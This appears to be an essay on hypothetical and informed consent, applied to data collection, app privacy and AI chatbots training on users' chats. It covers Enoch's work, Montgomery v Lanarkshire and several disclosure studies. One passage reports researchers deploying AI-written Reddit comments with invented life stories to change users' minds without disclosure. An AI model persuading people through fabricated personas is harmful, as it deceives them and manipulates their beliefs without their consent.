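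In a passage that Dworkin quotes, Rawls says his imaginary agreement is worth considering because it is based on conditions that we already accept or could come to accept on reflection. Taken this way, the agreement is a method of working out what is fair and does not have to bind anyone. Stark adds that Dworkin's objection has no force against theories that use hypothetical agreement to justify moral rules, since nobody thinks the duty not to harm people depends on having consented to it. Clayton (2015) points out in *Rawls and Dworkin on hypothetical reasoning* that Dworkin's own theory of justice also relies on hypothetical reasoning. But none of this would help a company that wants to use someone's health records, because it ordinarily needs her permission to do so.

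### Enoch's defence

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) tries to explain why hypothetical consent seems to matter for a patient but not in many other cases. One of the two objections he starts with is that consent is a power, which has no effect unless someone uses it. On this view, saying that a person would have consented is like offering a thirsty man water that would have existed in other circumstances.

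The other objection is that hypothetical consent does no work:

1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would have consented.
2. She would have consented because of certain reasons, such as wanting to live.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of the patient's reasons.
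5. So her hypothetical consent does not help to justify it.

Enoch is willing to accept the first four steps but denies that the last one follows. He draws an analogy with scientific explanation. Several physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If any of them would have produced the same biological effect, solubility explains the effect better than the particular structure does. Similarly, the patient might have agreed because she feared death, loved life, always obeyed doctors or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion would be permissible in every one of these cases, what matters is that she would have agreed, whatever her reason.

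Enoch answers the objection about water by asking why people want actual water or actual consent. A thirsty man wants something to drink, so imaginary water is useless to him. But if hypothetical consent can satisfy some of the reasons for wanting actual consent, it may sometimes be an adequate substitute.

He looks for those reasons by comparing five people who need a transfusion:

| Patient | Attitude to the transfusion |
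|---|---|
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Refuses on religious grounds |
| Conscious anxious patient | Refuses because he is afraid of needles |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse on religious grounds |
| Unconscious anxious patient | Would refuse because he is afraid of needles |
| Unconscious patient with no objection | Would agree |

Enoch thinks it is clearly permissible to treat the last two patients. He is unsure about the others, but finds it more troubling to treat the unconscious Christian Scientist than the unconscious anxious patient, although neither would have consented. Asking what they would want if they were rational does not explain the difference, because we can suppose that reason would remove both the faith and the fear.

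Enoch explains that the objections differ in depth. The anxious man may see his fear as something he is stuck with and would like to lose. The Christian Scientist wants to have her commitment and to act on it, and she sees it as part of who she is, so treating her against it is an attack on who she is. Enoch calls the value of living by one's own deep commitments "nonalienation."

People also care about having the final say, which Enoch calls "sovereignty". Suppose his daughter, worried about his health, will not pass him the salt at dinner. He explains that he understands the risk and that it is his body, but she still refuses. He has no deep commitment to salt, so nonalienation is not at stake, but she has taken away a decision that was his to make.

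Hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation, because a doctor can treat a patient in line with her commitments without hearing from her. It cannot serve sovereignty, which requires a decision the person actually made. Enoch uses this to explain why, when someone has refused sex, no claim about what she would have agreed to makes it permissible. He also concludes that hypothetical consent cannot make a government legitimate, since a dictatorship that suited everyone's deep commitments would still give them no say.

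One might object that only the person's commitments matter here, not their hypothetical consent. Enoch tests this with an unconscious Christian Scientist who would have weakened in the face of death and asked for the transfusion. His faith counts against treating him, but his hypothetical consent counts in favour. Enoch finds the case unclear and suggests that both matter.

This account explains well why philosophers disagreed about the patient and the contract, but it relies heavily on intuitions about cases, as Enoch acknowledges. It is also hard to apply, because an observer must predict what a person would say and judge how deeply she holds her reasons. The observer may not be able to tell apart two users who would refuse data sharing, even if one has a passing worry and the other has built her life around guarding her privacy.

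### When someone could have asked

An unconscious patient cannot make a decision, so respect for the patient's sovereignty gives the doctor little reason to wait. Flo's users could decide, and the company could have asked them on screen.

In another of Enoch's examples, a man is about to cross an unstable bridge. A bystander knows about the danger but does not share a language with him, and the interpreter has not arrived. Holding the man back may be permissible, because he would agree if he knew about the bridge. If they shared a language, the bystander could warn him, and grabbing him instead would be much harder to justify.

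Enoch also mentions a case from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. A colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent it if you took it without asking. You can predict her answer perfectly and still wrong her by not asking. Similarly, if a company correctly predicts that 95% of its million users would agree to a new use of their data, and goes ahead without asking, it acts against the wishes of 50,000 people. It also denies the other 950,000 the chance to decide, even though they would have agreed.

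A company can reply that nobody wants to be asked about every small change. This is true, and for trivial matters a good prediction of their answer may be enough. Enoch reports a suggestion from the philosopher Tom Dougherty about gently touching a sleeping train passenger to wake her at the last stop. Her hypothetical consent may only be evidence that she would not mind, and that evidence may be all we need when the stakes are so low.

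People can also agree in advance that their silence will count as consent. Edward imagines a board whose members sign a contract saying that silence after a clear request for objections will count as consent, whatever they intended. A user could similarly authorise an AI assistant to change minor settings without asking her each time. She would then have decided for herself how minor settings should be handled. But her permission would not extend to practices she had no reason to think it covered.

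### Liking the outcome and refusing the right

Informed preference and hypothetical consent can also give different answers about the same person. Suppose Mina's app sends her records to a hospital that studies complications in pregnancy. If she learned about the study she would be delighted, because her sister nearly died of one. But if the company asked her for the right to send her records to any researchers it chose, she would refuse. The reverse can happen too, and four combinations are possible:

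| | Would grant the right | Would refuse the right |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes the outcome** | Mina, if the hospital asks to use her records for this study | Mina, if the company asks to choose the studies |
| **Dislikes the outcome** | A board member who prefers Thursdays but lets the chairman set the date | Mina, if an insurer asks for her records |

Some of this is still a matter of preference, because a general right covers later uses as well as this one. If the company would share Mina's records ten times a year, and she would value nine of those uses at $1 each but pay $50 to prevent the tenth, the right would leave her $41 a year worse off. She could therefore have an ordinary reason to refuse it even if she approved of most of the uses.

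But she might refuse even if she trusted the company to choose well every time, just as Enoch wants to decide about the salt even if his daughter is right about his health. A system that rates only outcomes would count all ten uses as successes and miss the objection.

A defender of informed preferences could accommodate the objection by counting Mina's wish to be asked among her preferences. Enoch makes a similar point about idealised advisors. Some of people's deepest commitments concern having the final say about sex, so an advisor who knew of these commitments would not want anyone to go ahead without the person's actual agreement. Including Mina's wish to be asked would make the prediction of her preferences more accurate, but the company could act on that wish only by asking her.

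### Attitudes that have adjusted to poor options

Consent may not be enough even when the person knows the facts and has the final say. Enoch (2020) argues in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that everyone should regard consent as both important and suspicious. Someone who cheerfully hands his wallet to an armed robber does not make it the robber's property. Oppressed people sometimes consent to their own oppression, which can be a sign of how severe it is.

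Enoch criticises John Stuart Mill for treating women's consent to Mormon polygamy as decisive without asking what had shaped their wishes. Mill strongly condemned the practice but thought the state should not forcibly end it, because the women entered into it voluntarily. Enoch does not say that this conclusion was wrong.

An adaptive preference is one that has adjusted to the options available. The usual example is the fox who stops wanting grapes when he finds that he cannot reach them. This differs from uninformed acceptance because the person may know every relevant fact. Telling a driver that her car's manufacturer sells her data will not change her attitude if she has known for years and stopped minding because every manufacturer does it.

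Enoch suggests that people may form adaptive preferences for the wrong kind of reason. In the fable of the fox and the grapes, the height of the vine is a good reason for the fox to stop jumping, but it does not make the grapes less sweet. Enoch argues that adaptive preferences lack autonomy when injustice caused them, but he does not think that all of them are suspect. Imagine two women who have each given up wanting to be a pilot, one because her eyesight is poor and the other because the airlines in her country refuse to hire women. On this view, only the second woman's new preference lacks autonomy. Satisfying that preference benefits her less, and the preference gives others a weaker reason not to interfere.

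This qualifies Enoch's earlier account. The second woman may have come to believe wholeheartedly that women should not fly, and be glad that she believes it. Her attitude is then as deep as the Christian Scientist's. Enoch therefore adds that not every deep commitment is enough for nonalienation, and that its causes can matter. But somebody must then decide which arrangements are unjust, and people disagree about that. If it is unjust that drivers cannot buy a car that keeps their data private, a contented driver's consent counts for less than it seems to, whereas it counts in full if this is only inconvenient. Her own attitudes would not settle which it is.

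Puryear would probably say that the driver consents either way. He agrees that people do not stay voluntarily if brainwashing or oppressive conditioning has made them insensitive to reasons for leaving, but he does not think ordinary patriotic upbringing goes that far. Getting used to what carmakers do seems milder still. Enoch's test is stricter because an unjust lack of options can undermine a preference even when the person can still reason about it. But Enoch draws only tentative political conclusions, partly because of sovereignty. The driver's saying that she is content with the car and wants to keep it is a reason to leave the decision to her, even if injustice explains why she is content.

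## Telling people first and then asking

Enoch thinks that a bystander who shares a language with the man at the bridge should warn him instead of grabbing him. The last of the five answers makes this a general rule. If people can learn the facts and answer for themselves, an observer should tell them and ask, and should not substitute an inference for their answer. Observers should use estimates of what people would say only in emergencies, for trivial matters, or when nobody can reach the people concerned.

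The rule avoids a problem that several of the other answers could not solve. An observer cannot infer how much a shopper would mind a sweatshop she never suspected, but he can ask her once she knows. The rule also leaves the decision to her. It doesn't settle how much to tell her or how often to interrupt her. Doctors and courts have argued over such questions for about fifty years under the name of informed consent.

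### What a patient has to hear

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three legal standards for what a doctor must disclose:

1. The professional standard covers what doctors in the field customarily mention.
2. The reasonable person standard covers what a reasonable patient would find relevant.
3. The individual standard covers what this patient would find relevant, given her own values, even if other people would think those values odd.

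The choice between these standards was the main issue in the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have large babies, and there was a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck. Her obstetrician did not tell her this. The obstetrician thought that serious harm to the baby was very unlikely even if the shoulders got stuck, and that diabetic women who heard about the risk would all ask for a caesarean section, which she considered bad for them. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby went short of oxygen for up to 12 minutes and has cerebral palsy.

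The Scottish courts applied the professional standard and found no negligence, because expert witnesses testified that it was reasonable to keep quiet. The Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second half of the test comes from an Australian case about a patient who was already blind in one eye, so a risk to the other eye was far more important.

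The obstetrician was confident in her estimate of what her patients would choose if informed, and she used it to decide what not to tell them. The court treated the same estimate as evidence that they needed to know. The court's reasoning also applies outside medicine. If a company keeps quiet about a practice because it expects users to object, that expectation shows that the practice matters to them.

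Montgomery had a degree in molecular biology, and her mother and sister were both family doctors. She had said she was worried about the baby's size, but the Scottish courts found that she had not asked about specific risks. Quoting an earlier judge, the UK Supreme Court said it was unreal to expect a patient to ask questions when she may not know there is anything to ask about. The patients who know least need information most and are least able to ask for it.

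The court allowed some exceptions. A patient can decline to hear about the risks, and a doctor can withhold information that would seriously damage the patient's health. But a doctor cannot use the second exception to prevent a choice he thinks unwise.

Hall (2024), in *Informed Consent in the Restatement of Medical Malpractice*, reports that American states are split almost evenly between the professional standard and a patient-centred one. Hall helped to draft a summary of the law that sets out both. He hopes they are converging, because medical schools now teach doctors to think about what patients want to know. The two standards could differ greatly in a profession without that tradition. Under a standard based on custom, the maker of a period tracker could stay silent about selling data as long as its competitors did the same. Hall's draft partly guards against this by basing the professional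 standard on what other doctors consider acceptable, which may be stricter than what they do.

### Telling people and being understood

A person can hear a fact without taking it in. Hall notes that a doctor's liability depends on whether the doctor made reasonable efforts to explain, because courts cannot easily establish what a patient understood. Gutmann Koch (2024) argues that this standard is too weak, and that doctors should have a legal duty to make sure patients understand the risks, benefits and alternatives.

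Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies that tested what clinical trial participants had understood. Most participants usually knew that they could leave the trial. Far fewer understood the risks. In an American cancer study 20% did, and in a malaria vaccine study in Mali 7% did. The share who understood that their treatment would be assigned at random ranged from 10% to 96%.

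People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In one of the studies, which involved 105 patients in Argentina, 51% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% did well on a test of it. In *Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials* (2022), patients mostly reported good comprehension, but 20% could not correctly name their diagnosis. Asking people to explain what will happen next is therefore a better check than asking whether they have understood.

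These results probably understate what good explanations can achieve. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska left out studies that tried to improve understanding, and almost all the tests relied on memory, in one case up to five years later. In *Understanding Informed Consent* (2026), participants in Romania averaged 6.81 out of 8 on questions about a standard consent scenario.

Millum and Bromwich (2021) argue in *Informed Consent* that a person can give valid consent without understanding everything she has been told. She must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. They think the main purpose of disclosure is to stop the person asking from controlling her decision by withholding facts. They reject the usual view that a patient must understand whatever the doctor must disclose, which implies that many trial participants never gave valid consent.

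This is a plausible account of permission, since a researcher who explains a trial clearly and honestly has not cheated anyone. But people can permit something without endorsing it, so an AI system that learns from people's answers should also record whether they understood the question.

### The limits of asking

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), argues that no consent can cover everything. People consent to an action under some description, and their consent does not extend to whatever follows from that description. At Alder Hey, an English hospital, some parents agreed to the removal of tissue from their children's bodies and then objected when doctors removed organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents were logically right, because they had agreed only to what they had in mind. Longer consent forms do not solve the problem,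 since one can always add more detail to a description, and too much detail overwhelms the reader.

O'Neill proposes giving people a limited amount of accurate information, with easy ways to get more and to withdraw consent later. She argues that a patient who decides from the first page alone has judged that it was enough. But the patient can base that judgment only on the first page. If the first page had told a Flo user that her entries were private, she would have had no reason to click through to a second page about Facebook. The facts most likely to surprise people therefore have to come first.

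The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make a more practical objection in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). Lawmakers respond to one problem after another by requiring a new disclosure, and most people ignore these disclosures. One document may be too long to absorb, and even short ones add up. A person with 60 apps, each with a policy that takes 40 minutes to read, would need a full working week to read them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers should largely stop requiring disclosures. Schneider had argued earlier that many patients would rather leave some decisions to their doctors.

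This objection is strong against standard documents that try to tell everyone everything, but weaker against telling people the one or two facts that would change their decision. Montgomery needed only a few sentences. Still, every official who adds a warning thinks it is one of the important ones, so someone has to choose which warnings to include.

The party that already knows the facts is usually best placed to tell people about them. If a million users each spend 40 minutes searching a policy for surprises, they spend about 670,000 hours in total, whereas the company could list the surprises in an afternoon. However, the company may not want to. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* cites a 1998 review which found that people who receive more information about a trial tend to agree to it less often. This gives anyone seeking agreement a reason to disclose little.

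Whoever writes the question can also influence the answer in other ways. Lillehammer, in *Autonomy, consent and the "non-ideal" case*, points out that asking for consent can itself be manipulative, as when someone exploits a generous person who is anxious about saying no. Some requests are barely questions, such as "Do you mind if I push ahead?", where the person asking usually expects one answer.

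Asking repeatedly also gets people to agree. Suppose a user has an 80% chance of refusing each time an app asks for her contacts, and the app asks once a week until she agrees. After ten weeks, there is an 89% chance that she has said yes. A company can avoid this by accepting the first answer and making it as easy to refuse as to agree. But the company would still choose which facts to mention, which is a good reason for courts to set the standard of disclosure instead.

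### When an AI agent should ask

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, study AI agents that can question a user before they act. For example, a user may ask a robot for her favourite drink when the robot doesn't know what it is. Liang and colleagues call a task, or "round", ambiguous if even the best guess from what the agent knows would be wrong with probability ε or more, where ε is some fixed number above zero. If there are T rounds and a share γ of them are ambiguous, an agent that never asks can expect at least

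ε × γ × T

errors. Errors therefore grow in proportion to the number of ambiguous rounds. A better guessing method cannot prevent this, because the definition already assumes the best possible guess.

Now suppose that the agent asks k questions before acting in each ambiguous round, and that each question has m possible answers. Liang and colleagues call a question balanced if every possible answer reduces the probability of a wrong action to at most 1/m of what it was. After k balanced questions,

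probability of error ≤ probability of error before asking ÷ m^k.

For example, an agent that faces 1,600 ambiguous rounds and would guess wrong in half of them can expect 800 errors. Asking two balanced questions per round reduces this to at most 200 errors if each question has two possible answers, and to at most 50 if each has four.

The same calculation gives a way to limit the number of questions. An agent should ask only if the answer could change what it does, and only if

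reduction in the probability of error × cost of an error > cost of the question.

Suppose that an error costs the user $10, answering a question takes attention she values at 20 cents, and the agent starts with a 50% chance of being wrong. If each two-answer question halves that chance, the first saves her $2.50 on average, the fourth saves 31 cents and the fifth saves 16 cents, so the agent should stop after four. This rule counts only the errors that a question prevents, so it would need an exception for decisions that people want to make themselves even when the agent could predict their answer.

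The proof assumes that users answer truthfully and without mistakes, that the agent can always find a balanced question, and that preferences stay the same. The first assumption matters most here, because a truthful answer may still be uninformed. If an assistant had asked a Flo user in 2018 which of two period trackers she wanted, she might have truthfully named Flo because she thought it was private. In the proof, her answer would count as correct. To learn what she would endorse, the assistant would have to tell her in the question that one app sends her entries to Facebook and the other does not.

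Liang and colleagues also tested agents on simulated users, with at most one question per task. The agents first learned each user's tastes and took a test without any help. The researchers then changed the users' tastes, let the agents learn again and gave them a second test. In the household robot tasks, the agents chose correctly this often:

| Agent | First test | Second test, after tastes changed |
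|---|---|---|
| Remembers nothing | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Asks before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Learns from corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

Once tastes had changed, the agent that could only ask did worse than the one with no memory. Its notes on what each user liked left no apparent ambiguity, so it stopped asking. In a shopping task it handled the change better, but still did worse than the agents that learned from corrections. Corrections helped because the simulated users could see that the agent had brought the wrong thing. People who never see the result of an action cannot correct it in this way.

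An agent that treats silence as approval would make a similar mistake. It would be confident that users accept a practice, so it would see no reason to ask them.

### Permission to train on chats

The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini say they store users' conversations and train their models on them, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026). Users can delete past chats or turn off some features in their settings. The privacy researcher Jennifer King told ABC News that outsiders know little about how companies clean the data before training. She advises users to opt out of training where they can.

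In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer products for permission to train on their chats. Existing users saw a notice with the switch already turned on. A user who accepted to get back to work left the same record as one who read the notice and agreed.

O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, points out that inaction may reflect ignorance, fear, cynicism or idleness instead of consent. People may leave a setting unchanged for any of these reasons, or because they approve of it.

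Suppose a company switches training on for half of its new users and off for the other half, without explaining the setting to either group. In the first group, 90% leave it on, and in the second, 85% leave it off. If the two groups are alike and people change the setting only when they mean to, then at least 15% of users want training on and at least 10% want it off. The remaining 75% would leave either setting alone. The share who would allow training if they had to choose could be anywhere from 15% to 90%. If the company had switched training on for everyone, it could have announced that 90% of its users had agreed.

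Defenders of opt-out rules sometimes compare them to organ donation, where some countries presume that people agree unless they have said otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a policy may not need to rely on consent, because an organ greatly benefits the recipient and removing it does little harm to the dead person. A developer could likewise argue that training on chats improves a model for everyone and does little harm to each user. That argument might justify the practice, but it would not show that users approve of it.

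A company could learn more by making every user choose, with neither option selected in advance. The wording would still matter, because "Help improve the model for everyone" and "let us keep your conversations and train on them" could describe the same setting. Under the test in *Montgomery*, the company would have to mention whatever a reasonable user would think significant, such as whether employees may read the chats and how long it keeps them. It should also explain what happens if a user changes her mind. O'Neill observes that a patient who withdraws consent cannot have her appendix put back. Similarly, a user who opts out can stop the company from training on her chats in future, but the company cannot easily remove what a model has already learned from them.

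Even informed consent covers only the person who gives it. A woman who asks a chatbot how to help her sister through a divorce also tells the company about her sister, who hasn't agreed to that. Doctors face the same problem when patients describe their relatives' illnesses. For large databases, O'Neill suggests splitting the decision into two steps. The public would first approve a system for collecting and using data, with ways for people to check that it follows the rules. Individuals would then decide only about their own information within that system.

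## How attitudes change when people are told

Telling people what they have been accepting matters most if some of them would then stop accepting it. Researchers have tested whether this happens with data collection, hidden algorithms, AI-written text and livestock farming, and their results range from large reversals to no change.

### Tracking and tailored advertising

Marketers often say that people want advertisements suited to their interests. Turow, King and colleagues tested this in *Americans Reject Tailored Advertising and Three Activities That Enable It* (2009), a telephone survey of 1,000 American internet users. At first, 66% said they did not want such advertisements and 32% said they did. Interviewers then asked the 32% whether tailoring would still be OK if it relied on each of three kinds of tracking:

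| Tracking that the interviewer described | Total who rejected tailored ads | Share of the 32% who withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | – |
| What people do on the website they are visiting | 73% | 22% |
| What they do on other websites | 84% | 56% |
| What they do offline, such as in shops | 86% | 63% |

The totals probably exaggerate the effect of learning about tracking. Interviewers asked the later questions only of people who had said yes, so rejection could only rise, and people who had refused because they imagined something worse could not change their minds. The study also had no control group, and the question changed from what people wanted to what would be OK. The differences between the three kinds of tracking are more informative, because these flaws affect all three alike. More than twice as many people withdrew their approval over tracking on other websites as over tracking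 on the site they were visiting, so they were probably responding to the facts and not just to being asked again.

Other surveys have measured attitudes only after telling people. In *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead, 2019), 963 American Facebook users opened a page listing the interests and traits Facebook had assigned to them for advertisers. Most (74%) had not known the list existed. After seeing it, 51% said they were not comfortable with Facebook making it, and 36% said they were. Of those who thought their list was inaccurate, 78% were uncomfortable, compared with 48% of those who thought it was accurate, so some users may have objected more to the errors than to the list itself.

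Many chatbot users are similarly uninformed. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. About 54% did not know that developers could use what they typed to train models, and 77% were unsure whether they could opt out.

Two years later, 53% of the Americans surveyed for DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. When asked about the practice, 58% said they were uncomfortable. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the sample was 1,944 adults from an online panel and notes that DuckDuckGo sells a rival to the chatbots in the survey.

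Neither the Facebook survey nor DuckDuckGo's can show how much attitudes changed. Both count someone who had been uneasy about data collection for years the same as someone who was content until the survey.

### People who know and carry on

For *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Turow, Hennessy and Draper surveyed 1,506 American internet users by telephone and asked whether they would let a supermarket collect information about their grocery purchases in return for discounts. 43% said yes, and those who knew more about what marketers can do with personal data were more likely to accept. This suggests that ignorance is not the only reason people give up their data.

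Turow and his co-authors attribute this to resignation. Of the people who took the supermarket's offer, 57% were resigned to losing control of their data. But so were more than half of the whole sample, and resignation did not predict who would take the offer. The 57% therefore shows that many people who accept data collection dislike it, including some who understand it well, but not that resignation made anyone accept it. In the same survey, 91% disagreed that a discount makes it fair for a company to collect information without their knowledge.

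People may also keep using a service they understand because they find it useful. *PrivacySIM* (2026), a paper on predicting people's privacy choices, describes an earlier survey about chatbots in group chats on services such as Discord and WhatsApp. Many people underestimated how much of a conversation these bots could read, but even users who understood this well typically kept using the bots because of their usefulness.

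People may also keep using a service but change how they use it. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), participants used a panel that highlighted private details in their messages to a chatbot. Seven said the study had made them think more about privacy or become more cautious. One had started removing or faking such details before sending messages. A company that counted only how many people still used its chatbot would not notice this change.

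Some users have few ways to act on an objection. According to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI and Microsoft let users opt out of training, while Google's and Meta's policies gave no clear way to do so. Meanwhile, chatbot use keeps growing. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots, although more Americans expect AI to affect them badly than well.

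### How reactions settled after a hidden algorithm came to light

In 2015, Facebook's news feed showed users only some of what their friends posted. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, studied 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, and found that 25 did not know an algorithm filtered their feed.

The researchers built a program that showed each participant two columns, one with everything their friends had posted over a period of up to a week and one with only the posts Facebook had put in the feed. Some participants had thought that certain friends had stopped posting or did not want to share things with them, and discovered that Facebook had been leaving those friends' posts out.

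Nineteen participants were dissatisfied or angry about the missing posts. But as they looked through the posts, many noticed that these were often birthday messages and exchanges between other people. By the end of the session, 21 had come to appreciate the filtering. When participants could rearrange a sample of posts, they moved only 17% between "shown" and "hidden". They were less happy with Facebook's choice of people, and moved 43% of their friends to a different category.

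Two to six months later, the researchers emailed everyone and 30 people replied. Of these, 24 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before the study, and six were less satisfied. Even if all ten who did not reply had become less satisfied, most of the original 40 would not have. However, 83% of those who replied had changed how they used Facebook, for example by sorting posts by date or being more careful about what they "liked". One woman had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

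If the researchers had stopped after the first few minutes, they would have concluded that people objected to the filtering. The later answers are better evidence of what informed users thought, but the study had no comparison group, and participants had learned both that an algorithm existed and how to influence their feeds. Their satisfaction may have depended on this new control, so a company that disclosed its filtering without letting users change it might get a worse response.

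### The same text with a different label

Researchers can test whether people mind AI authorship itself by giving everyone the same text and varying only the stated author. Rubin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, which reports nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. Participants received supportive replies, all written by an AI model, and rated them as more empathetic when they thought a human had written them.

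Labels can also affect how much people believe a text. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to almost 5,000 people in the US and the UK. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people less likely to believe or share it, even when it was true or a human had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of labeling the headline false. Altay and Gilardi found that readers took the label to mean that AI had written the whole article without human supervision. If a journalist wrote an article and an AI model only edited it, the label would therefore lead readers who had wrongly assumed that no AI was involved to believe, also wrongly, that AI had written all of it.

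But labels do not always change people's reactions. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an AI model had written the argument, some saw one saying that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The arguments shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Disbelief cannot explain this result, because about 95% of the people who saw a label believed it.

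These findings are consistent with each other if authorship matters more for some purposes than others. Many people value a message of sympathy more if somebody felt the sympathy, but an argument for paying athletes can be equally good no matter who wrote it.

In April 2025, moderators of the Reddit forum r/changemyview revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there over about four months without telling users. Some included invented life stories, such as those of a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. People on the forum post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. The AI comments earned more than 100 deltas, and a draft paper reported that they changed minds at three to six times the human rate. Many users were furious when they learned of the experiment. Reddit threatened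 legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

The users who awarded deltas did not know who had written the comments, and the outcry does not show how many of them would have withdrawn their approval. Gallegos and colleagues' result suggests that many who were convinced by the argument itself would have kept their new opinions. But a reader who changed her mind because of a rape survivor's experience lost her reason for doing so when she learned that the experience was invented. Users could also object to the lies, or to being part of an experiment without their consent, while still thinking the arguments were good.

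### What people say about farm animals and what they buy

People's views on the treatment of farm animals often don't match what they buy. In a 2017 survey of about 1,100 American adults by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 49% supported banning factory farming and 47% supported banning slaughterhouses. Three quarters said they usually bought products from humanely treated animals. The institute estimates that about 99% of American farm animals live on factory farms, so many of these shoppers must be wrong about what they are buying.

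Voters are also more demanding than shoppers. About 63% of California's voters supported limits on the confinement of hens and other animals in 2008, when cage-free eggs had only a small share of the market. *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money* (Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk, 2019) is about this pattern. The two choices differ in more than sincerity, because a shopper pays extra for her own eggs and barely affects how farmers keep hens, while a law changes conditions for all the hens it covers and makes everyone share the cost. Kanwal and Tran cite a more general finding that people express different preferences depending on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or price them.

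Experiments that followed people after telling them about farming have had mixed results. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) randomly assigned more than 1,000 university students to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the first group and 29% of the second agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. In campus restaurant receipts for almost 500 of the students, meat fell from 52% to 45% of purchases in the first group and stayed at 52% in the second. But the first group had read and discussed an argument against eating meat, so the experiment tested persuasion as well as disclosure.

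*Effectiveness of a Theory-Informed Documentary to Reduce Consumption of Meat and Animal Products* (Mathur et al., 2021) reports three randomised experiments with a film about animal welfare, health and the environment. The film substantially increased people's intentions to eat less meat. However, when the researchers made it hard to guess which answer they were hoping for, people who had seen the film did not report eating less meat than the control group did 12 days later.

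An intention that does not last two weeks is weak evidence that a person's values have changed, but continuing to buy meat is not good evidence of approval either. A person may object to how farmers keep pigs and still buy bacon out of habit, because it is cheap, or because her family expects it.

### Facts that barely change opinions

Political scientists and economists have often corrected people's false beliefs and found that their policy views hardly changed. Many Americans, for example, greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in the country. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments over 11 years, in which giving people the correct figure did little to change their attitudes towards immigration.

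Kuklinski and colleagues (2000) found something similar for welfare in *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship*. They gave some Illinois residents facts about welfare, such as the amount a typical family received and the programme's share of the federal budget. These residents had the same policy preferences as those who did not get the facts. In a second study, the researchers first asked people to estimate welfare's share of the budget and to say what it should be. When some of them learned that the true share was much lower, they became more supportive of welfare spending. The fact seems to have mattered more when people could compare it directly with what they wanted.

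Information can also change what people think about a group or a problem without changing what they want the government to do. In *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?* (2020), Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal gave half of their American participants five statistics about immigration. These participants viewed immigrants more favourably, and still did four weeks later, but their policy preferences did not change overall. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Kuziemko and colleagues found that information about inequality made people much more concerned about it but only slightly changed their views on most taxes and benefits. The exception was the US estate tax, for which support doubled when people were told that only a very small share of estates pay it.

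Endorsement requires knowing only the facts that matter to the person. Someone who opposes the estate tax because she expects her children to pay it loses her main reason when she learns that they won't. The number of immigrants, however, may have little to do with why people oppose immigration. If people believe a correction and still do not change their view, the fact probably did not matter much to them, and their earlier attitude was better informed than it looked. Null results are therefore evidence for trusting what people already accept, at least with respect to the corrected fact.

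Researchers have to check that people believed the correction, as Gallegos and colleagues did. They should also be careful about applying results about immigration and welfare to hidden practices. Most voters have heard arguments about immigration for years and have settled views, whereas a Flo user who had never heard of the data sharing had no view of it to defend.

### What a shift in attitudes means

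When attitudes change after disclosure, the new information is only one possible cause, and the wording of the question can also matter a great deal. Turow and colleagues' 2009 report describes an industry survey in which about 57% of people agreed that they were comfortable with advertisers using their browsing history to show them relevant ads, as long as nobody could connect that history to their name. In Turow and colleagues' own survey, 87% said they definitely or probably would not let advertisers follow them online anonymously in exchange for free content. The samples differed because the industry survey relied on volunteers, but the wording also differed, and "relevant ads" sounds better than "follow you online".

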